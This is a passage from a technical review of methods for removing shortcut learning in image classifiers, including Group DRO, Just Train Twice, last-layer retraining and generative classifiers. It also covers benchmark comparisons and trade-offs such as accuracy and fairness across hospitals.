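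Choosing $\rho$ is also difficult. The best value for the position cue was about equal to the share of the image that the dot covered, and much higher values reduced accuracy. The team found this using clean test images, which a developer who doesn't know the cue may not have. The team had none for their real chest X-rays, so they could only show that the classifier's heatmaps moved from text in the corners towards the lungs.

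### Minimising the largest group loss

Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) therefore adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network settings $\theta$ that minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

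Sagawa and colleagues developed a practical algorithm for this:

1. Start with the same weight $q_g$ for every group.
2. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

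Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Suppose the losses are 2.0 for waterbirds on land, 0.8 for landbirds on water, 0.2 for waterbirds on water and 0.1 for landbirds on land, and that $\eta_q = 0.1$. If these losses stayed the same while the algorithm visited each group ten times, waterbirds on land would have 62% of the weight and landbirds on land 9%. In practice, the loss for waterbirds on land would fall as their weight rose, and the weights would shift again. An earlier version of the algorithm picked the worst group at each step and was sometimes unstable.

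Group DRO also needs the cue's value for every training image and a way to prevent memorisation. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images. The strong weight penalty discourages large weights, and early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data.

| Training | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
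| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, standard training and Group DRO both fit every training image almost perfectly, so there was no poorly fit group for Group DRO to improve. On CelebA, it made no difference. When restrictions kept the network from fitting every image, standard training fit the rare groups poorly and Group DRO did not. This is why the restrictions helped Group DRO but made standard training much worse.

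Small groups are also easier to memorise, so their training loss is a poor guide to their test loss. To allow for this, the team added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Adding such a term to the version with a strong weight penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

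Group DRO's advantage over fixed weights is less clear on images. After a wider search over settings, it scored 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 88.0% for equal sampling. On CelebA, the scores were 88.9% and 83.3%. The worst groups have few test images, and the standard errors range from about 1 to 3 points. The advantage was much larger on a language task, where Group DRO scored 77.7% and equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training.

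### Learning from the first model's mistakes

Recording the cue for every training image can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced these records with a network's own mistakes. A network that relies on the background will misclassify many of the birds whose background is misleading, so its errors show which images need more weight. The method has four steps:

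1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set in which each of these images appears many times and every other image once.
4. Train a second network on this set.

Stopping early matters because a fully trained network would classify every training image correctly and leave the list empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and worse when it trained for much less or much more.

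Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Group DRO still had higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

Liu and colleagues report that the list of errors contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Their other figures imply that the list had about 257 images in all, including roughly 70 landbirds on water and 135 waterbirds on water. So more than half of the errors were on birds whose background was not misleading. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds in the training set, which makes the first network less likely to predict them.

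Without these extra waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. When the team replaced each listed image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance between groups, and partly by balancing the classes, rather than by finding particular difficult images. For example, including each listed image 20 times would lower the background rule's score on the new training set from 95% to about 74%.

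The method does not need cue labels for training, but it does need them for choosing the settings. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy on validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%. A few labelled images were enough to avoid this. Worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with 119 validation images instead of the usual 1,199, but fell to 76.0% with about half as many. Someone must still know what the cue is to label these images.

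Other methods without group labels had the same weakness. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network. It fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds when the team tuned it for average accuracy.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers computes a weighted sum of the numbers produced by the layers before it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022 that developers should keep everything else and retrain only this layer. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, works as follows:

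1. Train a network in the standard way, or take an existing one.
2. Collect a smaller set of images with equal numbers from each group.
3. Run the images through the network and save the numbers that reach the last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to these numbers and the class labels.

Suppose the last layer receives $h_1$, which is 1 for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $h_2$, which is 1 for water and $-1$ for land. Standard training might produce the score $h_1 + 3h_2$, which is $-2$ for a waterbird on land, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, $h_2$ is uncorrelated with the label, so the new layer might compute $2h_1$ and classify the bird correctly.

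A new last layer can only recombine the features it receives from the earlier layers. If retraining it makes the network much better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds, the earlier layers must already have represented the core feature, the bird, and the old last layer gave it too little weight. This is the reverse of the problem with linear probes, which can detect a spurious cue that the network doesn't use.

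*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) used Deep Feature Reweighting as a baseline on Waterbirds and ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. In the paper's version of ISIC, half of the benign lesions but 0.5% of the malignant ones have a coloured bandage beside them, so the worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage. The table shows worst-group accuracy. AlexNet is an older convolutional network with far fewer layers than ResNet-50.

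| Network and data | Standard training | New last layer, 25 images per group | New last layer, 200 images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

With 200 images per group, the new layer more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages. The network had therefore learned a good deal about malignancy, even though it relied mostly on bandages. With 25 images per group, the new layer did worse than the old one, probably because ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its last layer and 100 images in total are too few to fit that many weights.

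AlexNet's results on Waterbirds show the method's limit. Using eight times as many images made no difference, but training the network on the same balanced images raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%. Some of the information needed to recognise the birds apparently never reached the last layer. This is consistent with Tsoy's finding that later layers tend to lose core features.

All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. They may have learned the useful features from ImageNet rather than from standard training on data with a shortcut, so the results are weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

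### Deleting a direction

A network may represent a cue as a direction in one of its inner layers, so that moving in that direction makes the cue seem more present. If $x$ is the list of numbers that the layer produces for an image and $v$ is the cue's direction, with length 1, we can delete the cue by projection:

$$x' = x - v\,(v\cdot x).$$

The dot product $v\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $v$. The formula subtracts that component from $x$, so later layers cannot use anything along $v$.

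Projecting out the cue's direction leaves the core feature intact if the two are at right angles. For example, let the cue's direction be $v = (1, 0)$ and the core feature's be $u = (0, 1)$. An image with a cue value of 3 and a core value of 1 has $x = (3, 1)$. The projection gives $(0, 1)$, so the core value is still 1.

Now let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that the core feature shares part of its direction with the cue. The same image has $x = (3.6, 0.8)$, and the projection gives $(0, 0.8)$, which removes a fifth of the core signal. If the core value is 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best possible accuracy without the cue falls from 97.7% to 94.5%. With $u = (0.96, 0.28)$, which is nearly parallel to the cue, it falls to 71.2%.

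Developers also have to estimate $v$, usually by training a linear classifier to separate images with the cue from images without it. If most of the images with rulers show melanomas, the estimated direction for "ruler" may point partly towards "melanoma". Deleting it would then remove some of the evidence of disease, even if the true directions are at right angles.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, describe a framework for finding such directions and correcting them, which they call Reveal2Revise:

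1. Cluster the images by which parts of an inner layer mattered for the prediction, and ask an expert to judge the unusual clusters.
2. Use the images in a suspicious cluster to estimate the cue's direction. Rank the other images by how far they extend along it, have a person check the highest-ranked ones, and estimate the direction again with the corrected labels.
3. Correct the model.
4. Test it on clean images and on images with the cue added to every class.

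Step 1 resembles SpRAy, but it clusters on an inner layer, so it can also find cues whose position varies between images. In a network trained to detect melanoma, it grouped the images with rulers together, whereas clustering ordinary attribution maps left them scattered across the plot. It may still miss a cue that appears in most of a class's images, because those images don't look unusual.

For step 3, the team compared projection with two alternatives. One applies the projection only to images that seem to contain the cue. The other retrains the network briefly with an extra penalty on how fast its output $f$ changes along the cue's direction, which in simplified form is

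$$\lambda\,\big(v\cdot\nabla_x f\big)^2.$$

They added a dark circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to melanoma images; a timestamp to images of diseased digestive tracts; and extra brightness to chest X-rays of enlarged hearts. Each cell of the table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images, followed by its accuracy when images of every class have the cue.

| Correction | Skin (circle) | Digestive tract (timestamp) | Chest (brightness) |
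|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87%, 28% | 97%, 62% | 81%, 44% |
| Projection | 82%, 59% | 83%, 92% | 72%, 76% |
| Projection if the cue seems present | 87%, 60% | 97%, 92% | 81%, 76% |
| Penalty along the direction | 86%, 76% | 97%, 96% | 82%, 79% |

Projection helped on images with the cue but lowered performance on clean images by 5 to 14 points, as we would expect if useful features shared the cue's direction. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". Projecting only when necessary avoided the damage on clean images, but it did no better than ordinary projection on images with the cue, so the damage presumably remained on those. The penalty did best overall, perhaps because retraining lets the network rearrange its features around the deleted direction. Because the cues were planted, the team had clean test images and exact labels, which are harder to get for a natural cue.

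### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can help when the same neurons respond to both a cue and a core feature. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list, in which only a few entries are active for any image, and then reconstructs the original numbers from that list. Each entry tends to stand for one recognisable thing. If $x_i$ is the layer's output for image $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction and $h_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the longer list, training minimises

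$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_{ij}|\Big)$$

over $M$ images. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate and the second keeps most entries near zero.

Ahsan and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on the numbers that reach a classifier's last layer. They then measured how strongly each entry correlated with the cue in a small set of labelled images. They zeroed the 1% of entries with the highest correlations and passed the reconstructed numbers to the original last layer, leaving the classifier itself unchanged.

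With 25 labelled images per group, worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 rose from 33.5% to 74.9% on ISIC and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. Retraining only the last layer with the same images gave 20.6% and 78.4%. The test sets had only 100 images per group, so chance alone could explain the advantage over last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, but not on ISIC.

The autoencoder worked less well on AlexNet. On Waterbirds, it reached 41.2% with 25 images per group, compared with 58.4% for a new last layer. On ISIC, it did better than a new last layer with few labelled images but worse with 200 per group. The method's main advantage is therefore that it can work with very few labels, provided the network represents the cue separately enough for the autoencoder to isolate it.

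The method can even work with labelled images from only one class. When the labelled images were all of benign lesions, with and without bandages, ResNet-50 still reached 74.3% on malignant lesions with bandages. Because all the labelled images have the same diagnosis, an entry that changes with the bandage is unlikely to represent malignancy. A hospital with very few pictures of malignant lesions with bandages could therefore still use the method.

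The team also found that accuracy hardly changed until they had switched off more than 70% of the entries. They took this as a sign that the autoencoder reliably separates the cue from the core features. But many entries may almost never be active, so switching them off would do nothing.

### Penalising the wrong explanation

If someone can mark where the cue is, training can discourage the network from using that part of the image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 under the name Right for the Right Reasons. They added a penalty on the gradient inside the marked region, which in simplified form is

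$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\sum_p \left(M_p\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right)^2,$$

where $M_p$ is 1 if pixel $p$ is in the forbidden region and 0 elsewhere. The network can lower the penalty by making its output less sensitive to those pixels. The method needs a mask for each image that contains the cue, which takes far longer to draw than a yes-or-no label, and it can't handle a cue such as brightness that has no location.

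Pahde and colleagues included this penalty in their comparison and gave it perfect masks for the planted cues. On images with the cue, it raised accuracy from 28% to 51% for the dark circle and from 62% to 82% for the timestamp. The penalty along a direction, which needs no masks, reached 76% and 96%, respectively.

A likely weakness is that the gradient can be zero at pixels the network uses, as it was for the source tag in the earlier horse example. The penalty would then be zero too, so training would leave the shortcut in place.

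Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, marked the region that the network should use, the lungs, rather than the one it should avoid. Their heatmaps come from the last convolutional layer. If $F_c(u,v)$ is the strength of feature $c$ at position $(u,v)$ and $w_c$ is that feature's weight in the score for the correct class, the heatmap is

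$$H(u,v) = \max\Big(0, \sum_c w_c F_c(u,v)\Big).$$

A second network learns to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from outlines of the lungs. At the same time, the classifier learns to diagnose the patient and to produce heatmaps that the second network classifies as outlines. The developer discards the second network after training, so it doesn't slow the classifier down.

In one standard network, the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%, and the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.898 to 0.926. This is weak evidence that the network relied less on shortcuts, because the test data matched the training data and a shortcut would still have worked. The team also created rotated, flipped and blurred copies of X-rays in the rarer classes before splitting the data, so copies of one X-ray could be in both the training and test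 sets. In the viral pneumonia class, nearly three quarters of the 5,000 images were such copies. The detailed results for this network cover 2,000 images, although the stated test set has 9,000.

A more general problem with heatmaps from a late layer is that information from a cue has usually spread to other positions by then, as Wang and Lu found. A network could therefore use a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, move that information to the lung positions, and produce a heatmap that highlights the lungs. Because it is easier to change a network's explanation than its behavior, these methods need to be tested on data where the relationship between the cue and the label has changed.

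### Modelling the image given the label

The classifiers discussed so far learn $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, how likely the image would be if the label were $y$, and then chooses the label by Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built image classifiers of this kind from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and are best known for generating pictures. To classify an image, they add random noise to it and ask the model to predict the noise, once for each possible label. They repeat this with different noise and choose the label with the smallest average error. In symbols, they replace $\log p(x \mid y)$ with

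$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ is the image with an amount of noise set by $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction.

Because of gradient starvation, an ordinary classifier learns little more once it can label most images correctly from the background. A generative model avoids this because it has to reconstruct the bird as well as the background. Li and colleagues checked this on a set of online comments, using a generative language model. The ordinary classifier's gradient on comments that fit the spurious correlation quickly fell to almost nothing, while the generative model's stayed high throughout training.

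They compared the two approaches on five data sets, training every model from scratch and using no group labels, even to choose the settings. The table shows accuracy on the worst group or, for Camelyon, on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. FMoW contains satellite images.

| Data | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
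| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier's gain on Waterbirds is very large, but on CelebA it was hardly better than balancing the classes. On the online comments, its average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training. Just Train Twice did poorly here partly because it needs to be tuned for the worst group and wasn't.

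The team ruled out two other explanations. Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the diffusion model's size was probably not the reason for its success. The team also trained a language model to predict both the comments and their labels, without giving it the label first. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as without the extra task, so the model had to learn how the input depends on the label, not just model the input.

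Modelling every feature does not mean relying on every feature equally. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that describes each class by a bell curve. In their artificial data, the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, the core feature is $y$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the cue is $By$ in 90% of examples and $-By$ in the rest. With unlimited data, the classifier gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. The contributions to the score are then

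$$\text{core: } \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{cue: } \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2}\times B = 4.4.$$

The cue's size $B$ cancels out, so this classifier does not rely more on a larger cue. This removes one advantage that available features have in ordinary training. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the core feature contributes 89 and the cue hardly matters.

With $\sigma = 0.6$, however, the core feature contributes only 5.6, and the classifier correctly classifies only 63% of the examples with a misleading cue. The best rule for the training data would classify 84% of them correctly, because the cue would contribute only 2.2. The classifier gives the cue too much weight because it models a two-valued feature as a bell curve. In the team's own simulations with this much noise, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both matched and shifted tests. So generative classifiers have an advantage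 when the core feature is more consistent than the cue, but they can lose it when the core feature is noisy, as signs of disease often are.

Diffusion models are also slow at classifying images. An ordinary network classifies an image in one pass, while a diffusion model needs a pass for each combination of label and noise sample. Li and colleagues consider this too much computation to be practical at present.

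## Do image classifiers do their intended task better once shortcuts are removed?

The answer depends on how often the cue misleads in the images that the classifier will meet. Suppose model A relies on a shortcut and is right 97% of the time where the cue holds but 70% of the time where it misleads. Model B mostly ignores the cue and scores 93% and 91%. If the cue misleads in a share $p$ of the images, their overall accuracies, in per cent, are

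$$A(p) = 97 - 27p, \qquad B(p) = 93 - 2p.$$

The two models are equally accurate when $25p = 4$, or $p = 16\%$. If the cue is misleading in 5% of images, as in the Waterbirds training set, model A is more accurate, at 95.7% compared with 92.9% for model B. If it is misleading in half of them, as in the Waterbirds test set, model B is more accurate, at 92.0% compared with 83.5% for model A.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. A mistake where the cue misleads may be worse than others, for example because it means missing a patient whom no doctor has examined yet. If it is five times as bad, model B is already the better choice when $p$ is above about 4%.

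Most of the gains in the previous section are in worst-group accuracy, which is usually measured on images where the cue always misleads. They show that removing shortcuts can work, but a developer who expects few such images could still end up with a less accurate classifier.

### Comparing methods under the same conditions

The people who propose a removal method usually test it themselves, so independent comparisons are valuable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) ran a large one, called DomainBed, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained networks on all the domains but one and tested them on the remaining one.

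They compared standard training with eight other methods, including Group DRO with domains as the groups and several methods that train a network to represent all domains alike. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the study three times to see how much the results varied by chance, training 45,900 networks in total.

They concluded that carefully implemented standard training was as good as the state of the art. The table compares their standard training with the best earlier results they found, averaged over test domains.

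| Collection | Best published method | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST (digits) | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

The comparison in the table isn't quite fair to the older methods, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 for every dataset except the digits, whereas most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. But a better network and ordinary image augmentation apparently helped at least as much as the special methods did, so an earlier gain of a point or two is weak evidence that a method works.

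DomainBed is also an indirect test of shortcut removal. In every collection except Colored MNIST, where the domain changes how the image relates to the label, a new domain mainly changes what the images look like. A method could therefore be useless for recognising objects in sketches and still stop a network from relying on backgrounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, came closer to the question with a benchmark called SubpopBench. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods, including Group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining, on 12 data sets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. To separate shortcuts from other problems, they wrote the probability of a label as three factors:

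$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y),$$

where $x_{\text{core}}$ is the core features and $a$ is the cue. A spurious correlation distorts the middle factor, and having too few examples of one class distorts the last.

Waterbirds has both problems. Suppose a bird on a land background is too blurred to recognise, so the core features give no information about its class. In the training set, 5% of waterbirds and 74% of all birds are on land, which makes the middle factor 0.068 for "waterbird". Since waterbirds make up 23% of the images, the probability that the bird is a waterbird is 0.068 × 0.23, or 1.6%. Balancing the two classes would raise this probability to 5%, even though the background would predict the label as strongly as before. Some of the progress on Waterbirds may have little to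 do with shortcuts, which fits the earlier finding that Just Train Twice works partly by balancing the classes.

Yang and colleagues count only four of the 12 data sets as containing a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, CelebA, a set of cat and dog images, and a set of chest X-rays from more than one site. Existing methods improved performance on the worst group when the problem was a spurious correlation or an imbalance between classes. They helped little when some kinds of image were merely rare in the training data or missing from it.

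Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can reduce precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. Suppose 10% of patients are ill. One model detects 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients, while another detects 85% and wrongly flags 12%. If the two groups are ill and healthy patients, worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 85%. But precision falls from 77% to 44%, so more than half of the patients the second model flags are healthy. That might be acceptable for screening but not for deciding whether to operate.

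### How much depends on the base model

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues report that standard training already teaches networks features of both the object and the background. They based last-layer retraining on this observation.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov and colleagues compared training methods by retraining each network's last layer on balanced, held-out images. If a removal method had produced better features, its network should then have had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than the others.

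Features from standard training were generally about as good as those from methods designed to protect the worst group, while the choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference. This suggests that many removal methods mainly change how much weight the final decision gives to each feature. A developer with a small, balanced set of images might gain more from a better pretrained network and a new last layer than from a special training method. This approach fails if the network never learned the core feature well. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, for example, a new last layer did much worse than retraining the whole network.

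It also makes published gains hard to interpret. If one team starts from a stronger pretrained network than another, its method will look better even if the method contributes nothing.

### Choosing settings with knowledge of the cue

Developers normally use held-back validation data to choose each method's settings, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs or the strength of a penalty. If that data is labelled with the value of the cue, the choice relies on knowledge that a developer who didn't suspect the shortcut would not have.

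A method's apparent advantage on the worst group can come partly from using group labels to choose its settings. Suppose a new method reaches 97% accuracy on average and 65% on the worst group with one setting, and 94% and 88% with another. A developer who looks only at average accuracy picks the first setting, while a researcher with group labels picks the second and reports 88%. If the same researcher tunes standard training for average accuracy, up to 23 points of the method's apparent advantage could come from the choice of settings. In practice, tuning without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 24 points for Just Train Twice and about 34 for Learning from Failure.

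Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They compared three:

1. Hold back some images from each training domain, pool them, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the pool.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that do best on average on the domains left out.
3. Choose the settings that do best on images from the test domain.

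They call option 3 an "oracle" and do not consider it a valid benchmarking method, because nobody has such images in advance. They included it for comparison, but limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and did not allow early stopping. Many earlier papers did not report how they chose their settings.

Yang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the worst-performing class. This requires ordinary class labels but no group labels, and it worked surprisingly well. However, it may depend on validation data in which the cue is often misleading. For example, one network might recognise 97% of waterbirds on water and 60% on land, while another recognises 95% and 90%. The table shows each network's accuracy on the waterbird class as a whole.

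| Validation waterbirds | 97% and 60% network | 95% and 90% network |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on land, as in training | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| 50% on land | 78.5% | 92.5% |

When the validation images are like the training images, the rule selects the network that relies more on the background. It selects the network that relies less on the background once more than about 6% of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, half of them are on land. A researcher can therefore ignore the group labels and still benefit from them, because someone else used them to build the validation set.

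### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real photographs can contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a data set with two. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a sedan, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant. The two cues are independent, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the images. In the test set, each cue matches the car half the time.

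The team reported accuracy on a matched test and how far it fell when one or both cues were misleading. The accuracies in the table are the matched-test accuracy minus these drops. The Group DRO rows differ in which cue the team had labelled.

| Training | Matched test | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
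| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With labels for the background alone, Group DRO gained nearly 10 points when the background was misleading but lost 17 when the object was. With labels for the object alone, it gained when the object was misleading and lost when the background was. A developer who labelled only the background and tested only for it would have considered the first result a success.

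This is strong evidence because the planted cues are known exactly and the effects are large. Retraining the last layer with labels for one cue also made the network rely more on the other, but by much less. The team's choice of when to stop training is unlikely to explain these effects, since standard training gave almost the same results whichever cue labels they used to make that choice.

Labelling both cues solved most of the problem, but Group DRO's accuracy on the matched test fell by six points, and it was slightly less accurate than standard training when only the background was misleading. If each cue is misleading in the same share of images, independently of the other, the figures in the table imply that Group DRO with both labels is more accurate overall than standard training only when that share exceeds about 28%.

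A smaller drop in accuracy does not always mean a better classifier. In another method, the team discarded training images until all eight groups were the same size, which left about 1% of the images. Accuracy then fell by only 6.3 points when both cues were misleading, compared with 69.2 points for standard training. But accuracy on the matched test was just 71.1%, and the classifier did worse than the standard one in every column except the last.

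Methods that infer the cue from a network's early mistakes had a different problem. A single list of mistakes can't represent two cues equally well if the network learns them at different times. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the neighbouring object in 61%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore corrected mainly for the background when its first network was trained for one epoch, and it relied on the object more than standard training did. When the first network was trained for two epochs, Just Train Twice relied less on the object and more on the background.

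Li and colleagues' own remedy trains several last layers on top of one network. Each layer learns from images with a different alteration, such as a swapped background, and another classifier sets each layer's weight for a new image. Accuracy was 96.7% on the matched UrbanCars test and 90.8% when both cues misled. By the same calculation as before, the method becomes more accurate than standard training when each cue misleads in about 8% of the images. The developer doesn't have to label the cues in individual images but must know which kinds of cue to alter and be able to alter them.

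The ImageNet results are less clear. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. A ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all objects, so the shortcut probably reduced accuracy on cartons even on the usual test. Adding a similar watermark to every validation photograph reduced the model's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

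Training the last layer on repainted photographs, which reduces reliance on texture, appeared to strengthen the watermark shortcut. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before this training and by 36 points after it. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three photographs. The background gap grew by half a point. Some other methods had larger side effects, but most changes on ImageNet were about this small, and UrbanCars is much better evidence for the dilemma.

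### Who loses when a cue is removed

Removing a cue can lower accuracy even if the core features fully determine the label. Khani and Liang proved this for linear models in *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2021). The drop occurs when there are too few training examples to determine how every core feature affects the label.

A tiny example shows how. Let the label be the sum of two core features, $y = z_1 + z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ and $y = 1$, and a cue $s$ that also equals 1. Many combinations of weights fit it perfectly, and gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest squared weights. Without the cue, the model is $\hat{y} = z_1$. With the cue, it is

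$$\hat{y} = 0.5z_1 + 0.5s.$$

Suppose a new example has $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$, so $y = 1$. The model without the cue predicts 0, because it puts no weight on $z_2$. The model with the cue predicts 0.5 if $s = 1$ and $-0.5$ if $s = -1$. Removing the cue therefore raises the error from 0.5 to 1 for people whose cue is informative ($s = 1$) and lowers it from 1.5 to 1 for people whose cue is misleading ($s = -1$).

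Khani and Liang found that removing a cue could also reduce accuracy on balanced data, where each label occurs equally often with each value of the cue, and could make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. Neural networks trained on CelebA and on online comments behaved similarly. One remedy was to use the model with the cue to label extra, unlabelled data, then train a model without the cue on that data. In the tiny example, $z_2$ would vary in some of the extra data if there were enough of it, so the second model could learn something about $z_2$.

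A correction may also fail to carry over from one hospital to another. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang, Zhang, Gichoya and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) examined networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes. The networks used demographic shortcuts, and correcting for these narrowed the performance gaps between patient groups on data like the training data. On data from other hospitals, the corrected networks were often no longer the fairest, and networks that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer.

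A plausible reason is that some corrections offset one bias with another. Suppose a network's risk scores are 0.1 too high for older patients at one hospital, and the correction learns to subtract 0.1 from the score of anyone who looks old on the X-ray. At a hospital where the original scores would have been right, the correction makes older patients' scores 0.1 too low. A network that can't recognise age would avoid this error but may be less accurate where age is useful, so the hospital has to weigh that possible loss of accuracy against the risk of the error.

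### When it pays to keep an unstable cue

Eastwood and colleagues (2023) argued in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that if a cue still carries information in a new domain, it may be better to relearn how to use it than to discard it. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, trains one predictor on features whose link with the label stays the same across the training domains and another on features whose link changes. In a new domain, it uses the stable predictor's predictions to relearn how the unstable features relate to the label, so nobody has to label the new images.

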